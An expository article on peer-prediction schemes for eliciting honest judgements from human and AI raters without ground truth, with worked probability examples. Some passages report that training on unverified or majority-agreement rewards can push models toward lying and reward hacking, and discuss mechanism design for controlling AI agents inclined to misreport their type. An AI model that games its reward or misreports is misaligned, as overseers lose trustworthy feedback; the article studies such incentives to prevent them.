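# Eliciting honest judgements from people and AI raters whose beliefs are unknown

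## Paying for judgements that cannot be checked

Information elicitation without verification, a field on the border of economics and computer science, studies how to get honest judgements from raters when nobody can check the answers. The raters are people and, lately, AI systems. The designer sets the questions and rewards using a rule called a scheme ("mechanism" in the research literature). Without an answer key, the designer can only compare raters' reports with one another. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) called their way of doing this the peer-prediction method. Peer prediction now refers to a family of schemes that score a report by how it relates to the report of a peer, another rater of the same item.

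Rewards matter because raters have reasons to be careless or dishonest. Forming an opinion takes time and effort, and the benefit goes to other people. Raters may also want to be nice, fear retaliation, or worry that an unusual opinion will harm their reputation.

### Where the problem arises

Many of the early examples came from online reviews. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes mention a diner who keeps quiet about a good restaurant so that it does not fill up. They also mention crowd workers, who earn a small sum for each image or web page they label and can raise their hourly rate by clicking without looking. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) report that students grading each other's work gave every submission the maximum grade, which earns everyone full marks if the course averages the grades.

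AI companies now buy such judgements in bulk. They hire people to compare two answers from a language model, then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two reasons why the quality of this work is hard to monitor. First, a preference between two paragraphs usually has no correct answer to check it against, unlike the label on a picture of a cat. Second, the company cannot judge an annotator by the finished model's performance, because training mixes data from many sources. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* adds a further difficulty, which is that the model may know more than its raters. For instance, raters may be unable to tell from reading the model's code whether it will run.

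The rater is increasingly a language model. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), this has become the dominant way to evaluate AI output. In some training set-ups, an AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the score is used directly as the reward. These judgements still need to be checked. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested numerous frontier models as judges of research and coding agents and found substantial noise in their verdicts.

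The truth can be unavailable for different reasons. Miller and colleagues point out that there may be no objective fact, as with a product's "quality", or that only the product's owners may know the fact, as with how often a machine breaks down. Sometimes the outcome depends on the report, as when an admissions officer with a veto can make a negative rating come true, or arrives too late to motivate anyone. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds the case of a firm that hires an adviser to estimate its chance of bankruptcy. If the firm goes bankrupt, it cannot pay the adviser for having been right, so the adviser does best to report no risk.

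### What a rater believes

Suppose an AI system answers a technical question, and several raters judge the answer separately. The answer is sound with probability 0.7. A rater who studies a sound answer concludes that it is "good" with probability 0.9. Flaws are easy to miss, so a rater who studies an unsound answer concludes that it is "good" with probability 0.4. Given whether the answer is sound, the raters' mistakes are independent of one another.

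A rater's signal is their private conclusion, here "good" or "bad". A prior is a probability held before seeing the signal, such as the 0.7 for a sound answer, and a posterior is the same probability revised after seeing it. If all raters start from the same three numbers (0.7, 0.9 and 0.4), they have a common prior.

Before looking at the answer, a rater expects to see "good" with probability

Pr(good) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75.

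Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the answer is sound, given each signal:

Pr(sound | I saw good) = 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84

Pr(sound | I saw bad) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

From these the rater can work out what a peer probably saw:

Pr(peer good | I saw good) = 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.82

Pr(peer good | I saw bad) = 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54

| What the rater has seen | Answer is sound | Peer saw "good" | Peer saw "bad" |
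|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "Good" | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| "Bad" | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The last two columns show the rater's belief structure, meaning the probabilities the rater gives to a peer's signals before and after seeing their own. Belief structures may differ between real raters. For example, someone who thinks this AI system is right only half the time, but agrees with everything else, would put 0.47 where the table has 0.54. Witkowski and Parkes think it is unreasonable in practice to assume that everyone holds the same prior.

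### When the truth comes out later

If a panel of specialists will decide next month whether the answer was sound, the designer can pay each rater without using their peers' reports. Each rater states a probability that the answer is sound, and a scoring rule calculates their payment from that probability and the panel's verdict. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating their real belief gives a rater a higher expected payment than stating any other probability.

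One such rule, the quadratic rule, pays a rater who states a probability y that the answer is sound 2y − y² if it proves sound and 1 − y² if it does not. Suppose a rater who saw "bad" believes the answer is sound with probability 0.28. Stating 0.28 earns the rater 0.80 on average, while stating 0.84, as if they had seen "good", earns 0.48. The expected loss from misreporting under this rule is always the square of the difference between the stated and real beliefs, here 0.56² or about 0.31.

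The designer doesn't need to know any of the numbers in the table for this, and the raters don't need to agree on them. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. Lehmann notes that the incentive remains even if a check is unlikely. For example, a designer could get honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate as long as there is some chance that a team will repeat at least one of them. Lehmann therefore advises designers to use verification instead of peer comparison wherever verification is possible. Liu and colleagues take a similar approach, tying an annotator's bonus to a small set of "golden questions" for which the company is nearly certain of the right answer.

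### Paying for agreement

Without a panel or golden questions, the obvious substitute for the truth is another rater's report. One scheme pays each rater a dollar for matching a randomly chosen peer and nothing otherwise. Lehmann traces the idea to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish in which two players label the same picture and score when their labels match. The flaw is that players have a reason to withhold knowledge they don't expect others to share. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx will type "lynx", because the partner probably cannot tell one lynx from another.

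When a rater's pay depends on other raters' reports, honesty cannot be the best choice regardless of what the others do. The most a designer can hope for is that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing their behaviour alone. Driving on the left, for example, is an equilibrium when everyone does it. A scheme is truthful if honest reporting is each rater's strictly best choice when the others are honest.

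In the example, paying raters for agreement can reward lying even when the peer is honest. A rater who saw "good" matches the peer with probability 0.82 by saying so, and has no reason to lie. A rater who saw "bad" matches with probability 0.46 by telling the truth and 0.54 by saying "good", so lying raises the expected payment by eight cents for every dollar paid for a match.

This rater trusts their own judgement and puts the probability that the answer is unsound at 0.72. But nine in ten raters call a sound answer "good", and four in ten say the same of an unsound one, so "good" is still the better guess about what another rater will say. Miller and colleagues found the same thing in their own illustration, which uses different inputs and in which a buyer who has had a bad experience puts the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 0.54.

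The problem gets worse once raters anticipate one another's strategy. If the peer also says "good" regardless of what they observe, "good" always matches and an honest "bad" earns nothing. Everyone then collects the full dollar, whereas honest raters would match only 73% of the time (0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.46). This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which reports do not depend on what anyone observed. It eliminates honest "bad" reports, which the designer needs most because one such report lowers the probability of a sound answer from 0.70 to 0.28, while an honest "good" raises it only to 0.84.

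Raters can be pressured to agree even when no bonus depends on it. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former raters of Google's AI products for a Guardian article, which is reproduced in full in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them said that when two raters disagree, they hold a consensus meeting, and the more domineering one bullies the other into changing the rating. This is a single worker's account, and Google says that such ratings do not directly affect its models. But where this happens, the data would lose the opinions of the less forceful raters.

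Paying raters for agreement does sometimes work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, state the usual condition: whatever signal a rater sees, they must think a peer more likely to report that signal than any other. The example narrowly violates this condition after a rater sees "bad", because the prior probability of a sound answer is slightly too high. With the 0.9 and 0.4 unchanged, a rater who saw "bad" does better by reporting it whenever that prior is below 0.6. (The prior must also be above 0.1, or raters who saw "good" do better by lying.) The same payment therefore makes honesty the best choice for raters whose prior is 0.55 but rewards a lie from raters whose prior is 0.65. A designer who does not know the raters' prior cannot tell which behaviour the payment encourages.

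### What a repair would take

*Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) describes a trade-off between what a designer must know and what they must collect to reward honesty. A scheme that asks only for the judgement (an answer-only scheme) requires knowledge of the raters' beliefs. A designer without that knowledge can collect more, for example by also asking raters to predict one another's answers. Witkowski and Parkes argue that using past ratings to supply the missing knowledge is circular. If people rated honestly before there was any scheme, no scheme is needed, and if they did not, their ratings give the wrong prior.

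*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The designer must know the prior, and a scheme can have equilibria besides honest reporting, which may pay raters as much or more.

How much knowledge is enough also depends on how much honesty the designer requires. Under the strictest standard, every rater loses by lying, whatever signal they receive. A designer who only wants a reliable average can accept honesty from most raters. Radanovic and Faltings take this approach and count the dishonest reports that a scheme has to tolerate. In their setting, that number grows only logarithmically with the number of raters, so the dishonest share approaches zero as the number of raters increases.

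Another relaxation lets lying pay slightly more than honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) proves a guarantee of this kind: no combination of strategies earns more than shared honesty plus some small amount ε. Under agreement pay in the example, a rater who always says "good" earns 0.75 against honest peers, compared with 0.73 for honesty. The average gain is only 0.02, but every rater who sees "bad" has a reason to lie. The rare signal can therefore be lost completely even when the average gain from lying is small, so ε means little until it is compared with what an honest minority report earns.

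AI raters receive no money. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses the payments from a peer-prediction scheme as training rewards and as evaluation scores for ranking models. Training on these rewards pushes a model towards whatever kind of answer scores well. The paper proves that honest answering is an exact equilibrium if all the models share one prior. If their priors differ within limits and there are enough models, honest answering is, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than ε by deviating.

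If a training reward gives a model an incentive to lie, training pushes the model towards lying. Plain agreement is already used as a training reward. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same problem many times and earns reward for answers that match the majority. *TRUER* (2026) points out that this can reinforce a wrong majority and withhold reward from a minority that was right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prolonged training on rewards derived from model outputs, with no check against the truth, led to a collapse in performance and to reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect the reward without doing the task well.

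## When the designer knows how raters form their beliefs

In the example, a peer will probably say "good" whatever the rater has seen, but the probability is 0.82 if the rater's signal is "good" and 0.54 if it is "bad". The peer-prediction method, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005, uses that difference to reward honesty. It works if the designer knows how the raters form their beliefs.

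### Turning a report into a forecast

Raters still report only "good" or "bad". The designer, who knows the 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, calculates what a rater with that signal would believe about a peer and treats the report as a forecast of what the peer will say. Reporting "good" counts as forecasting "good" with probability 0.82 and "bad" with probability 0.18. Reporting "bad" counts as forecasting 0.54 and 0.46. The designer then uses a strictly proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the peer's report. Miller and colleagues list three suitable rules, including this quadratic one:

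score = 2 × (forecast probability of what the peer reported) − (sum of the squares of both forecast probabilities)

For a rater who reports "good", the squares add up to 0.705, so the score is 1.64 − 0.705 = 0.935 if the peer agrees. The four possible scores are:

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "good" | 0.935 | −0.345 |
| Rater reports "bad" | 0.577 | 0.417 |

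A report of "good" is a confident forecast, so it scores well if the peer agrees and badly otherwise. A report of "bad" is close to an even bet and scores about the same either way. A rater who saw "bad" can expect

honest: 0.54 × 0.577 + 0.46 × 0.417 = 0.503

lying: 0.54 × 0.935 − 0.46 × 0.345 = 0.346

so lying costs 0.157. A rater who saw "good" expects 0.705 from honesty and 0.548 from lying, which is the same loss. As when a panel checks the forecast, the loss is the squared distance between the two beliefs, here added up over both answers:

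(0.82 − 0.54)² + (0.18 − 0.46)² = 0.157

Raters don't have to do any of this arithmetic. If they trust the designer to do it properly and expect the peer to be honest, they can simply report what they saw. (If they expect the peer to say "good" regardless, they should say "good" too, just as under agreement pay.)

### How far apart the beliefs have to be

The method cannot distinguish two signals that leave a rater with the same belief about the peer's signal. Miller and colleagues therefore require stochastic relevance, which means that each signal must imply different probabilities for the peer's signal. The example would violate this condition if raters called sound and unsound answers "good" equally often, because a rater could then learn nothing about the answer or the peer's verdict from its own verdict. Miller and colleagues prove that as long as raters respond differently to different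 kinds of item, the condition fails only by coincidence, and a small change in the prior restores it.

If a rater's two possible beliefs about a peer are nearly identical, the method works almost as badly in practice as if they were identical. Suppose flaws are so hard to spot that raters call 85% of unsound answers "good", instead of 40%. The two beliefs then differ by only 0.005, and a rater who lies expects to lose only 0.00005, about 3,000 times less than before. Honesty is still strictly the best choice, but no rater would notice the difference unless the designer multiplied the payments enormously.

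Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which report is best, and Miller and colleagues use this to pay for effort. A rater who doesn't study the answer does best to say "good", and expects to score 0.615. One who studies it and reports honestly expects 0.654. If studying the answer takes a dollar's worth of time, the extra 0.039 has to be worth more than a dollar, so the designer must pay about $26 per point. The designer can outweigh bribes in the same way. If someone offers the rater a dollar to change a "bad" to a "good", a point has to be worth more than about $6.40.

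These calculations assume that raters care only about their average payment. If raters dislike risk, the designer has to know how much they dislike it to adjust the payments. Miller and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

### When the designer's numbers are wrong

Because a rater cannot influence the peer's report, the designer can add or subtract an amount that depends only on that report without changing the rater's best choice. If the designer subtracts 0.577 when the peer reports "good" and adds 0.345 when the peer reports "bad", the payments in the table become 0.358 for matching on "good", 0.762 for matching on "bad", and zero for a mismatch. With two possible answers, peer prediction is therefore equivalent to paying raters for agreement, with a different payment for each answer.

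Let p be the probability a rater gives to the peer saying "good". The rater should say "good" if 0.358p is greater than 0.762(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.68. This cutoff is midway between the two beliefs, 0.82 and 0.54. Agreement pay has equal prizes, so its cutoff is 0.5, which is below both beliefs.

The designer's knowledge matters only because it determines the cutoff. If the designer is wrong about the raters' beliefs, they still do best by reporting honestly as long as their two true beliefs lie on either side of 0.68. If the designer is right about the 0.9 and the 0.4, this holds for any raters whose prior is between about 0.36 and 0.88. A rater who thinks the AI system is right nine times in ten is outside that range. After seeing "bad", this rater still gives the peer a 0.70 chance of saying "good", which is above the cutoff, so the rater does better by saying "good".

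A designer can also err in the other direction, by having too much faith in the AI system. Suppose the raters' prior is 0.7 but the designer thinks it is 0.95. The designer then calculates beliefs of 0.89 and 0.78 and sets prizes that put the cutoff at 0.83. The raters' true beliefs (0.82 and 0.54) are both below that, so every rater does best by reporting "bad".

No other payment based on the two reports allows larger errors in the designer's model of raters' beliefs than the quadratic one. *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms* (Frongillo and Witkowski) proves that honesty still pays best under the quadratic payment when raters' beliefs differ from the model by up to half the distance between the two closest beliefs. In the example, a rater's probability for "good" can be almost 0.14 higher or lower than the designer thinks. A logarithmic rule, which also rewards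 honesty, would put the cutoff at 0.69 and leave slightly less room for error on one side.

A designer who tries to save money has much less room for error. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings calculate the cheapest payments that keep buyers honest about a product that is good with probability 0.8, when a buyer can gain 0.05 from outside by lying. The payments are 0.083 for matching on "high quality" and 0.15 for matching on "low quality". A buyer whose prior is 0.82 instead of 0.80, and who had a bad experience, then expects 0.087 from lying and 0.082 from honesty. The scheme is this fragile because the cheapest payments make honesty worth only slightly more than lying plus the outside gain. In tests on 2,000 randomly generated problems, tolerating errors of up to 0.1 in the prior raised the average cost about tenfold, though Jurca and Faltings note that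 their method demands more than is strictly necessary.

The designer must get the numbers from somewhere. Miller and colleagues propose estimating them from past ratings, by counting how many earlier products received good ratings 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular. The other proposal is to have raters state their priors as well. Jurca and Faltings show that this can reward lying if raters state the prior and the signal together. In their example, the buyer with a prior of 0.82 and a bad experience can claim a prior of 0.11 and report "high quality". That earns 0.176, including the outside gain, compared with 0.088 for complete honesty. Collecting the priors before raters see the item removes this opportunity. But Witkowski and Parkes point out in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs* that even with two kinds of product and two signals,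 each rater would have to report three probability distributions on top of the signal.

Some raters also know things that the designer's questions don't cover. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who has some idea of what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. The designer's forecast doesn't account for this knowledge, so the economist may adjust the report to bring the forecast closer to what the computer scientists will say. They suggest asking separately how good the proposal looks from each discipline's point of view.

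### AI agents with unknown preferences

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that act as well as report. The designer doesn't know an agent's preferences, capabilities or information. (An agent's "preferences" can simply describe the choices it consistently makes.) An agent's type includes all of these, along with its beliefs about the other agents' types. Each agent reports a type, the designer tells the agents what to do, and each agent's reward depends on the reports and on what the agents actually do.

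The scheme needs a separation condition: no two types that an agent might have can hold the same beliefs about the other agents' types. This is stochastic relevance again, with types in place of signals. If an agent claims to be a type that gives probability b to the other agents' actual reports, its reward is

Λ × [2b − (sum of the squares of all that type's probabilities)] − u

where Λ is a scale that the designer chooses and u is the payoff that the claimed type would get from the agents' actions. If the agents do anything the designer did not want, the reward is minus infinity.

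The part in square brackets is the quadratic score. Subtracting u cancels the agent's own stake in the outcome, so an honest agent is left with only its score. If the agent lies about its type, the formula subtracts the wrong payoff, and the agent may keep some private benefit. Let M be the largest benefit an agent could keep by lying, and let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types. A lie then gains the agent at most M and lowers its expected score by at least Λδ, so a scale Λ above M/δ guarantees that honesty is strictly better. With the beliefs in the running example, δ is 0.157, and a private benefit of 1 requires a scale of about 6.4, the same as for the one-dollar bribe.

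Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, each of type H or L. Half the time, the human wants both agents to take a certain action, and both are type H. The other half, the human wants neither to take it, and one agent, chosen at random, is type L. Both agents always prefer to take the action, so a type L agent has a reason to claim to be type H. A type H agent believes with probability 2/3 that the other is type H, while a type L agent is certain that the other is type H.

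Reporting H scores 7/9 if the other agent reports H and 1/9 if it reports L. Reporting L scores 1 if the other agent reports H and −1 if it reports L. An agent of type H therefore expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying, and an agent of type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying, so each expects to lose 2/9 by lying. Both types have the same preferences here, so M is zero and any positive scale works.

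Under the separation condition, the designer can get the agents to do anything they are capable of. This result depends on how much the designer knows. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows what every type believes, because beliefs are part of the definition of a type, but doesn't know which type an agent has. In the running example, the designer has the whole table of beliefs and lacks only the rater's signal. Qiu and colleagues do not assume this knowledge, and use an expert model to supply the probabilities. The payoff u may also depend on the true state of the world, in which case the designer would have to observe that state to cancel u.

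The result also requires that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit. This may be reasonable if the reward is a number in a training run, since raising it need not cost money, but a company paying human raters cannot raise Λ as freely.

### Bets on what others will say

Bergemann and colleagues call their result a benchmark in the spirit of Cremer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), which studies a seller with a single item. The bidders know something about one another that the seller does not. Each bidder reports how much the item is worth to them, and this report commits them to a particular bet on what the other bidders will report. The seller designs each bet so that, on average, it breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for one who got it by lying. The seller can then charge the winner the item's full worth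 to them, and earns as much as if the bidders had no secrets.

For these bets to work, types must have different beliefs, and no type's belief can be an average of other types' beliefs. The second requirement is called convex independence. Suppose three types of bidder think a rival is keen with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If a bet on the rival breaks even for the middle type, it either favours one of the other two or breaks even for all three, so the seller cannot make both of the others lose. A scoring rule can separate all three types because it doesn't have to break even. Bergemann and colleagues therefore need only the weaker separation condition, since their designer doesn't mind how much reward the agents collect.

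Human bidders can also refuse large bets or be unable to pay if they lose them. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* cites an earlier proof that the seller cannot capture the full surplus if bidders' losses are limited or if bidders dislike risk. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) calls the Cremer–McLean result a central puzzle of the field because it implies that people typically gain nothing or almost nothing from private information that is correlated with their beliefs.

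### The objection from fine details

Many economists think that results like this show a fault in the assumptions. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, describe a long-standing complaint that theoretically optimal schemes depend on details no real designer will know. They start from a 1987 remark by the economist Robert Wilson, who thought game theory should assume less and less common knowledge, including common knowledge of what one person believes about another's preferences.

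Their essay credits Zvika Neeman with finding, in 2004, a weak point in the Cremer–McLean argument. The seller cannot extract the full surplus if two bidders may have the same beliefs about their rivals but value the item differently, because no bet on the rivals' reports can distinguish the two. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) show that the claim that full extraction is nearly always possible depends on which family of priors one considers, and in particular on fixing the number of types in advance.

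The most demanding response is to look for schemes that work whatever people believe about one another, which Bergemann and Morris studied in *Robust mechanism design* (2005). According to Lopomo and colleagues' summary, such a scheme must make honesty each person's best choice whatever the other people's types are. (There are exceptions, including some settings where the payments must balance.) For raters who care only about their pay, this standard rules out any reward for honesty, because "good" and "bad" would have to earn the same amount for any given peer report.

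Lopomo and colleagues study the case where the designer knows people's beliefs only partly. They give each type a set of possible beliefs and require honesty to be best under all of them. In their main example, the set contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the assumed belief and weight ε on any other belief. In several standard settings, even a tiny ε rules out all but simple schemes such as the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

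Peer prediction with two answers is less sensitive to errors in the designer's model. Lopomo and colleagues' settings have a continuous range of types, so the belief sets of neighbouring types overlap however small ε is. The raters in the running example have only two possible beliefs, 0.28 apart, and the quadratic payments keep them honest for any ε below 0.17. A finer scale would reduce this margin. If raters chose among ten grades, and the beliefs these implied about a peer's verdict were evenly spaced from 0.54 to 0.82, neighbouring beliefs would be only 0.03 apart. An error of less than 0.02 in the designer's model could then make a false grade pay more than the honest one.

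## What a scheme must know if it asks only for the answer

The quadratic payments tolerate small errors in the designer's model of raters' beliefs, but the designer still needs a model. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) proves that no payment rule that asks only for the answer is truthful for every belief structure. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) credits Jurca and Faltings (2011) with stating this first.

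### One cutoff cannot suit every crowd

With two possible answers, the proof is short. Any payment that depends only on the rater's report and one peer's report consists of four amounts:

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "good" | a | b |
| Rater reports "bad" | c | d |

If a rater thinks the peer will say "good" with probability p, saying "good" instead of "bad" changes the rater's expected payment by

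p × (a − c) + (1 − p) × (b − d)

This is a straight line when plotted against p, so it crosses zero at most once. The crossing point is the cutoff. For honesty to be the better choice, the line must be above zero at the belief a rater holds after seeing "good" and below zero at the belief they hold after seeing "bad".

In the running example those beliefs are 0.82 and 0.54, so the line must slope upwards and cross zero between them. A stricter crowd judges a different AI system. These raters think that half the system's answers are sound, and that a rater will call 54% of the sound answers and 17% of the unsound ones "good". A strict rater who saw "good" thinks a peer has a 0.45 chance of saying "good", and one who saw "bad" thinks the chance is 0.30, so the cutoff for this crowd must lie between 0.30 and 0.45. The two crowds' ranges don't overlap, so no single payment keeps both honest.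 Agreement pay, with its cutoff of 0.5, fails with the strict crowd too, because those raters do best to say "bad" whatever they see.

Radanovic and Faltings reach the contradiction by swapping labels. If "good" and "bad" traded places in the running example, most raters would see "bad", and the cutoff would have to lie between 0.18 and 0.46. With more than two answers, the proof swaps only two of them. Comparing each rater with several peers doesn't help. Radanovic and Faltings argue that if a payment based on several peers' reports worked for every belief structure, the designer could average it over the other peers' likely reports and get a one-peer payment that also worked.

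With two answers, the designer can set a working cutoff knowing only the prior probability of "good". This prior is an average of the two later beliefs, weighted by how often each signal occurs, so it always lies between them. It is 0.75 in the running example and about 0.35 for the strict crowd. A cutoff at the prior therefore works for any crowd that shares that prior, however accurate its raters are. But knowing less leaves a smaller margin. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.75 is only 0.07 below the belief of a rater who saw "good", half the margin that the quadratic payments leave.

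This assumes that seeing an answer makes a rater more confident that a peer has seen it too. Radanovic and Faltings call such raters self-predicting. In their example, a diner whose meal comes late raises their estimate of how common slow service is, but may still expect most other diners to get their food quickly. Agreement pay needs a stronger assumption, that each rater thinks their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to have seen. That is reasonable if the question is how many people are in the restaurant. Both crowds above are self-predicting, and the impossibility theorem holds even if the designer knows that all raters are self-predicting.

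### A map of beliefs

Frongillo and Witkowski describe every answer-only scheme that uses one peer by drawing a map of the beliefs a rater could hold about the peer's report. With two answers, the map is a line from 0 to 1 showing the probability that the peer reports "good", and a scheme divides it at a cutoff. Answering "good" pays more if the rater's belief is above the cutoff, and answering "bad" pays more if it is below. The scheme is truthful exactly for those raters whose belief is above the cutoff after seeing "good" and below it after seeing "bad".

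With three answers, say "good", "fair" and "poor", the map is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that the peer will give one of the answers, and the centre stands for a belief that all three are equally likely. A scheme divides the triangle into three regions, one for each answer. Under agreement pay, each region contains the beliefs under which the peer is most likely to give that answer, so the borders run from the centre to the middle of each side.

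One of Frongillo and Witkowski's examples, with these labels added, has the following beliefs:

| What the rater has seen | Peer says "good" | Peer says "fair" | Peer says "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Fair" | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| "Poor" | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The belief of a rater who saw "poor" falls in the "fair" region, so agreement pay rewards this rater for saying "fair". A designer can move the borders by using the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on an answer that the designer expects to be rare. If the designer expects half of all reports to be "fair", a third "good" and a sixth "poor", honesty becomes the best choice in all three cases. The rater who saw "poor" believes "poor" is 1.5 times as likely as the designer expects, and "fair" only 1.1 times as likely.

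The shadowing method of Witkowski and Parkes also starts from expected frequencies. It treats a report as a forecast that raises the reported answer slightly above its expected frequency and lowers the others, and then applies the quadratic rule. The known schemes differ in where their regions meet and how their borders run:

| Scheme | Answer that pays best | Where the regions meet |
|---|---|---|
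| Agreement pay | The most probable one | At the centre |
| Peer truth serum | The one whose probability is the largest multiple of its expected frequency | At the expected frequencies |
| Shadowing method | The one whose probability exceeds its expected frequency by the most | At the expected frequencies |
| Peer prediction with the quadratic rule | The one whose belief, in the designer's model, is closest to the rater's | At the point equally far from all three modelled beliefs, if it is inside the triangle |

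*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* treats the peer truth serum as a generalisation of agreement pay that needs only a form of self-prediction. <!-- -->

(The paper, from 2025, is mainly about schemes that use many tasks.)

With two answers, the peer truth serum and the shadowing method have the same cutoff. With three, they can favour different answers for the same belief. Suppose the designer expects 1% of reports to be "poor", 4% "fair" and 95% "good", and a rater puts the probabilities at 2%, 1% and 97%. The rater may have seen "poor", whose probability has doubled, or "good", which has gained two percentage points. The peer truth serum pays best for "poor" and the shadowing method for "good". Frongillo and Witkowski point out a third reading, which compares the proportion by which each answer's chance of being wrong has fallen. For "good" it has dropped from 5% to 3%, and for "poor"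 only from 99% to 98%. Their scheme for raters who fit this reading pays a little even for some mismatches. The designer can't tell from the belief alone which reading is right, and has to know something about how raters form their beliefs.

### Which maps are possible

A designer cannot give the regions arbitrary shapes. A rater's expected payment for an answer is an average of fixed amounts, weighted by the rater's belief, so the border where two answers pay equally is straight. Each region is also convex, because an answer that pays best at two beliefs pays best at every mixture of them.

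Frongillo and Witkowski prove that the possible maps are exactly the power diagrams, a construction from geometry. Each answer gets a point v and a weight w, and a belief p belongs to the answer with the smallest value of

(squared distance from p to v) − w

To turn a scheme into a power diagram, let v be the list of payments for that answer, one for each report the peer might make, and let w be the sum of their squares. The expression then equals the sum of the squares of p minus twice the expected payment, so the answer with the smallest value has the highest expected payment. The conversion also works backwards, which gives the designer a payment rule for any power diagram. Each border in a power diagram must be perpendicular to the line between the two answers' points, so some divisions of the triangle into straight-edged regions are not power diagrams.

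If the regions fill the whole map and meet at a single point inside it, only one scheme fits them, apart from rescaling the payments or adding amounts that depend only on the peer's report. Agreement pay is therefore the only scheme that is truthful for every rater who thinks their own answer is the most likely. Extending it to other raters would mean losing some of these, because any belief added to one region has to come out of another.

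Frongillo and Witkowski also show that every answer-only scheme of this kind is a case of peer prediction with some scoring rule. A designer who pays for agreement therefore assumes something about raters' beliefs, even if the assumption is unstated. Frongillo and Witkowski suggest drawing the map from data instead, by asking raters about items with known answers, recording what each expects a peer to say, and fitting the borders to the results. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) uses power diagrams to study schemes with many tasks.

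### When raters see more than they can report

These maps assume that raters have exactly as many possible impressions as possible reports. But someone who reads an essay forms a more detailed impression than "good" or "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters whose impression is a number. In its main example, this number is the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer tells raters to say "high" if their impression is above 0.1, and pays them for agreement.

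If raters noticed only which side of 0.1 they were on, this would work. A rater on the high side would expect a peer to agree with probability 0.64, and one on the low side with probability 0.69. But a rater whose impression is 0.11 thinks a peer has only a 0.48 chance of being above 0.1, and so does better by saying "low". If raters just above the line say "low", the effective line moves up, perhaps to 0.13 and then to 0.16. Eventually everyone says "low". A line at exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error makes it drift up or down.

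On the map, the beliefs of such raters form a continuous stretch with no gap for the cutoff. Unequal prizes could move the cutoff to the belief of a rater at 0.1, but in this example the drift would start again as soon as the cutoff moved from there. The drift depends on raters noticing differences in expected pay, which are tiny near the cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues find that some schemes with many tasks or extra questions are more stable, though these often don't let the designer choose where raters put the cutoff.

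### Signals that no scheme can separate

Even a designer who knows the raters' whole belief structure cannot always elicit honest answers. *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) shows that a truthful scheme exists for every belief structure except those in which, for at least one rater, two different signals imply the same joint probabilities for the other raters' signals.

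The rater's payment can depend only on reports. After either signal, the rater expects the same pattern of reports from everyone else, so any given report has the same expected payment in both cases. The honest reports for the two signals must then pay equally well, and the rater loses nothing by swapping them. Extra questions don't help, because the same argument applies to any set of answers the rater might give.

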